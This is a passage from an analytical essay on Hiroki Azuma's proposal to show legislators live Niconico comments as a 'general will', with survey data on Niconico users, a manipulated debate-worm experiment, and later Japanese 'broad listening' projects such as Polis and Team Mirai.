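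Miyamoto pointed out that candidates still have to satisfy desires at election time. Azuma then proposed separating politicians from the media, for example by banning them from television and newspapers, though he admitted that this would not be simple. Miyamoto asked how voters would recognise a good candidate without any information about them. Azuma found this difficult to answer, because he did not believe that the masses could choose an elite. He called elections a "legacy system", patched together over time by people who had originally wanted to choose among themselves. He agreed with Miyamoto that casting a secret ballot resembles posting on Niconico.

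That concession seriously weakens the model, because if a vote is another anonymous expression of desire, then the people who are supposed to keep the database in check are in effect chosen through it. The media ban also conflicts with the model. Azuma wanted to protect politicians from the fast pace of the media, but his proposal brings the fastest medium into the committee room and puts every member on camera.

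### The Chinese comparison

Azuma said that democracy had never brought about anything right, and suggested that a system like the Chinese Communist Party's might work better. He described the party as an elite that deliberates, while an untamed capitalism outside it serves as the general will. In his account, the leaders monitor the general will when they make policy but do not simply obey it.

The Niconico model does resemble party rule, since Azuma's five steps would work without elections. Voters' power to dismiss members of a Niconico parliament distinguishes the model from it, but Azuma had less confidence in elections than in any other part of the system.

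Nakatani, the institute's chairman, observed that China's government censors the internet and singles out people with enough influence to move the general will. He thought the United States was doing much the same, as a former intelligence employee had just alleged. Azuma replied that there was probably no alternative to a state that monitors the unconscious desires visible online and sometimes steers or suppresses them. He again gave the example of hate speech, which he regarded as within the bounds of free speech. But it might attract followers and end in violence, so a government would have reason to stop it early. The principles of democracy and human rights forbid such intervention. Azuma said governments might still need to intervene in future, but that he did not know.

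Suppression would also make the display unreliable. People who expect the state to act against them for what they write will stop writing it, and politicians will no longer see their objections on the screen.

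## Has anything like it been tried, and does Azuma still defend it?

No assembly is known to have shown its members viewers' comments while they debated. But broadcasters and researchers have tried parts of Azuma's model, and their results are relevant to two objections to it. Mino doubts that the people who comment on Niconico can represent the public. Roth and Schäfer object that whoever writes the software decides what the "general will" looks like.

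### Who comments on Niconico?

Mino starts from "collective intelligence", the idea that a crowd can judge better than its cleverest member. The American journalist James Surowiecki made it popular with the story of a fair where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average of their guesses was very nearly right. Mino cites the information scholar Toru Nishigaki, who explains such cases by a theorem: if people err in different directions, their errors cancel. In its usual form:

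(error of the average)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the guesses

Suppose an ox weighs 500 kg and three people guess 440, 520 and 570. Their average is 510, so the left side is 10², or 100. On the right, the individual squared errors average about 2,967 and the variance is about 2,867, so the difference is also 100. Now suppose all three stand where the ox looks 100 kg heavier, and guess 540, 620 and 670. The variance is the same, but the average is 110 kg too high, and asking more people who stand in the same place would not help.

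Mino suspects that Niconico has this problem, since its users are mostly young and their comments could be as lopsided as those on 2channel. Nishigaki adds that collective intelligence is no use for questions without a right answer, such as whether the capital should leave Tokyo within ten years. He thinks people should settle those questions by deliberation. Azuma can accept that, since he does not let the crowd settle anything. But what the public feels is a matter of fact, and an unrepresentative crowd can give a wrong picture of it.

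Marukusu reports that by June 2018 Niconico had issued 73 million accounts, though one person can hold several, and that 2 million users paid for membership. Men made up 68% of users, and people in their twenties and thirties 64%. Seiji Sugimoto, a former head of public relations at Dwango, the company behind Niconico, told Marukusu that the audience for political programmes was slightly more male than that.

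In November 2014 Niconico surveyed its users for 72 hours and received 491,052 answers. Of these, 31.5% supported the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, and half supported no party. Asked which Pacific Rim country they disliked most, 38.1% chose South Korea, as did more than half of users in their thirties and forties. A minister watching Niconico during talks with Seoul would see much of this dislike, but could not tell from the screen how many other Japanese shared it.

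Statistical weighting can correct some of the imbalance. The figures are already adjusted for age. Support for the Liberal Democrats was 35.1% among men and 21.7% among women, so giving the sexes equal weight lowers the total from 31.5% to 28.4%. Such weighting cannot correct for differences between Niconico users and non-users of the same age and sex.

That difference can be large, as it was in the upper house election of July 2013, the first in which Japanese law allowed online campaigning. Newspaper surveys suggested that about 10% of voters had used what parties and candidates put online. In Niconico's poll after the election, just over half of respondents said online information had helped them decide how to vote. Marukusu attributes much of the gap to differences in the questions and the samples.

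Yet Niconico's forecast of the seats in the same election was at least as accurate as the newspapers' exit polls. So a skewed audience can still be informative if analysts know how to adjust for the skew. Election forecasters can improve their method by comparing their estimates with the result, but designers of Azuma's display would have much less to check it against, because no national vote records how people felt about a remark in committee.

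### Politics on Niconico and NHK

Niconico began making political programmes in 2009, mainly by streaming press conferences. The new Democratic Party government was opening these to online media, which the established press clubs had kept out. Hardly any of Niconico's staff had reporting experience, so they read out questions sent in by viewers. Viewers liked this so much that Niconico expanded its news coverage.

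In April and May 2010, Niconico was one of five companies that streamed the government's spending reviews, in which panels publicly questioned officials about whether their programmes were worth the money. Azuma was still writing his serial at the time. The streams came close to the first two of his five steps, since a public body deliberated live while viewers commented. But the comments ran across the viewers' own screens, and the procedure didn't require the panels to read them.

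Niconico then hosted larger political events. In November 2010 Ichiro Ozawa, one of the most powerful figures in the governing party, gave the site an exclusive press conference. After the earthquake of March 2011, the site showed the press conferences on the Fukushima nuclear accident live and uncut, which won over viewers who distrusted edited television reports. On 29 November 2012, shortly before a general election, the leaders of ten parties debated on the site, but they were campaigning and had no decision to make.

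Azuma wanted to reach people who take no interest in politics, and Niconico had a tool for this. When a programme finished, the site could send its viewers straight to a different one, so people watching sports or pop culture might end up watching politicians. According to Sugimoto, viewers still tended to stick to their own genre, but at important elections some who normally watched only entertainment did watch political programmes. This modestly supports Azuma's hope that an entertainment site can draw in people whom a party's website would not.

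Sugimoto also noticed that early viewers liked serious argument, but over time more viewers posted short remarks for fun. Azuma might welcome this, since he wanted reactions and left the arguing to politicians. But remarks made for fun are poor evidence of what people want from the government, and Marukusu regards most comments on political programmes as entertainment.

Ordinary television has also shown viewers' messages. Yuko Ueno, a policy researcher who questioned Azuma after his 2013 lecture, named three programmes on the public broadcaster NHK, including *News Web*, that ran tweets along the bottom of the picture. She did not think unsorted tweets amounted to the general will Azuma had in mind. The programmes also cannot show whether a comment stream restrains anyone in power, because the people in the studio explain policy and do not vote on it.

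### Who controls the display?

The old man in Roth and Schäfer's fictional dialogue distinguishes the data from the algorithm that selects, sorts and presents them. He fears that marketing departments, secret services and populists would try to control the algorithm, and he tells the fictional Azuma that the book deals with this danger only superficially.

The invented committee on maternity wards shows how much depends on such choices. Suppose 60 viewers inside the prefecture wrote all 480 of its hostile comments, and another 90 viewers there wrote the remaining 120 comments. A display that counts comments would show 80% hostility, while one that counts people would show 40%. Both figures are accurate, but the committee might well close the wards after seeing one and keep them open after seeing the other.

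An experiment in Britain suggests that a misleading display can influence even people who are watching a debate for themselves. *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, a 2011 paper in PLoS ONE by the psychologists Colin Davis, Jeffrey Bowers and Amina Memon, describes how 150 people watched a live debate between the party leaders during the 2010 election campaign. The screen also showed a "worm", a line meant to rise and fall with the reactions of a sample of undecided voters. The researchers secretly manipulated it so that one group saw a worm favouring Gordon Brown, the prime minister, and the other saw one favouring Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader.

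Most of the viewers did not notice, but the worm still affected who they thought had won, whom they preferred as prime minister and how they intended to vote.

The experiment tested viewers, not legislators. A committee member who has studied the subject for months, and whose party has told her how to vote, may be harder to sway. But she also has a stronger reason than any viewer to care about the line, because her seat depends on the public.

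The effect could also reinforce itself in Azuma's model, because Niconico viewers add to the stream they are watching, whereas the British viewers in the experiment could not influence the worm. If a false display persuades some Niconico viewers that everyone is angry, they may become angry and say so, which would make the display partly true. Publishing the code and the raw comments would let outsiders discover the fraud, though probably not before the committee had voted.

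### What did Azuma change his mind about?

Azuma's book opens with what he calls "a dream about the society of the future", a line quoted in The Japan Times. He seems to have begun doubting the dream before he finished the book. *Politics of Representation and Politics of Governance*, a reader's notes on a discussion in his journal *Genron*, describes the first half of the book as an argument for government by algorithm. According to the notes, Azuma came to worry as he wrote that it was unwise to present something so dangerous as a vision of a new democracy, so he concluded that a country needs both the database and deliberation. The reader calls this conclusion ambiguous. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with Roth and Schäfer's view that the serial began with a bolder plan.

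By 2013 he had also become "more and more sceptical" about reaching agreement online. When a questioner mentioned Iceland, which had invited the public to help revise its constitution over the internet, Azuma answered that this works only as long as everyone discusses the question on the same level. He said some Japanese feel any change to Article 9, the clause renouncing war, as an attack on their dignity. Pooling knowledge to find the best wording is then hopeless, because their objection is not about wording.

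This doubt was about deliberating online and did not apply to the comment display. If anything, it strengthened Azuma's case for the display, which would at least warn politicians that the argument over Article 9 was about more than its wording.

Azuma made the larger revision in 2023, in *Teisei kanōsei no tetsugaku* ("The Philosophy of Correctability"). By then, others had taken up the idea he had backed away from. The economist Yusuke Narita had proposed that algorithms should work out policy from data on what people want, consciously or not, and leave politicians with very little to do. Azuma calls such schemes "artificial intelligence democracy" and argues against them.

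Azuma uses "correctability" to mean a community's ability to reexamine its own rules and decide that it had misunderstood them. For example, after a country opens marriage to same-sex couples, its citizens may come to say that marriage was always about mutual care, although their grandparents would never have described it that way. The rule has changed, but people still regard marriage as the same institution. Azuma now thinks of the general will in a similar way. People find out afterward what they had willed together, and they must remain free to find out later that they were wrong.

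Software can also revise its results when new data come in, but Azuma argues that this is not enough because software treats people as members of groups. It predicts that someone will want a thing because people like her wanted it. She may want to reply that she is not that sort of person, or that she used to be and regrets it, but a prediction about her group gives her no way to do so. In 2013, Azuma had found the way Amazon's database incorporates a customer's refusal instructive. By this standard it is a defect, because nobody has to answer the customer.

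Azuma gave up the idea that the general will is already in the data and that a good enough computer could find it. He still believes that reasoned discussion alone cannot sustain a democracy, but he now puts more trust in less orderly talk, such as that of the noisy local associations Alexis de Tocqueville admired in nineteenth-century America. He also kept the display, which still appears in his lecture on the "semi-transparent interface".

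The argument from correctability is strong against government by algorithm alone. It is weaker when the algorithm advises people whom voters can dismiss, or when citizens can appeal its recommendations to a human official. Azuma's own model is of this kind, which may be why he could revise its philosophy heavily while leaving its design largely unchanged.

### Broad listening

The nearest thing to Azuma's model in Japanese politics today is "broad listening", the practice of collecting opinions from large numbers of citizens and using software to group and display them for decision-makers. Its best-known advocate is Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer who stood for governor of Tokyo in July 2024. He put his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code, so that anyone could propose changes. He came fifth, with about 154,000 votes.

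Azuma's *General Will 2.0* and his book on correctability both influenced Anno's campaign, according to the organisers' announcement for an event at the Genron Café that September, reproduced in Nishio's *Can democracy "really" be updated?* (2024). Anno appeared there with Azuma and the engineer Daisuke Katsura. While preparing his slides, Katsura reread the passage about projecting the general will onto a screen in parliament and remarked that this was "broad listening itself". One of the questions Anno liked best was why Azuma's argument had changed between the two books.

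Azuma admired Anno's campaign, but told him on election night that anyone serious about becoming a politician should think about ideology as well as technology.

He put a similar point to Nishio, an engineer who had set up an online discussion using a tool called Polis, asking how broad listening could decide anything when opinion was so sharply polarised. Nishio's *Polis Commentary for Mr. Azuma* answers that it cannot and is not supposed to. Polis participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and can add their own. The 100 people in this discussion had cast an average of 40 votes each, and nobody could take in all 4,000 by reading them. The software works out which votes tend to go together and displays the pattern.

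Polis can also distinguish sharp disagreement from complete indifference, which Azuma's vector sum cannot. If 50 people agree with one statement and 50 disagree, while all 100 pass on another, Polis displays the two results differently. It also shows whether the 50 who agree with the first statement vote alike on the others.

Nishio hopes that participants will be surprised to find, for example, that their opponents share their opinion on a different subject. If even a few people in a hundred respond by writing a statement that draws support from both camps, the debate can progress. Polis encourages this by showing a new statement less often if people vote on it just as they did on an earlier one. That may well be a good rule, but it also illustrates Roth and Schäfer's point, since the designers have decided which opinions deserve more attention.

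Nishio adds that nine participants in ten could vote without thinking, because Polis only records how people feel, and he asks Azuma if this isn't much like General Will 2.0. It clearly is in one respect, because Azuma's general will cannot decide anything either, so his question to Nishio also applies to his own model. If a display shows two hostile camps of equal size, a politician still has to choose between them and defend the choice, which requires the ideology that Azuma found missing in Anno.

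The two approaches differ more in the data they use. People who vote in Polis or send a proposal to a party know that they are making a political statement, so the objection that nobody asked for their consent largely doesn't apply. They can also give their reasons, which a search history does not contain. But they also have time to make their views sound more acceptable. Few people will express the kind of contempt for welfare claimants that appears on 2channel in a city consultation under their own names. Some projects also analyse social media posts, which makes them more like Azuma's database and raises the question of consent again.

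Timing is another difference. Officials usually get a broad-listening report before or after a meeting, when they can study it calmly and check it against other evidence. A committee can't learn from it that the mood changed when somebody mentioned a forty-minute drive.

Politicians have adopted broad listening much more readily than comment streams. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government used it to sort residents' ideas for its long-term strategy to 2050. In 2025 Anno helped launch Digital Democracy 2030, a project that offers parties and local governments free software for grouping opinions. He founded a party, Team Mirai, that May and won a seat in the upper house in July. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026.

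Azuma is still taking part in the discussion. In March 2026 he spoke at ZEN University, an online university that Dwango helped to found (archive.tw, *A Dialogue with Hiroki Azuma*, 2026). The programme covered technology and democracy, and how Japan could put "Plurality" into practice. Plurality is a movement to use technology to help people cooperate across their differences, and the term "broad listening" comes from it.

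Team Mirai's success shows that voters will support a party that promises to listen in this way, but not that the party hears from the people Azuma most wanted politicians to notice, who would never think of writing to a party.
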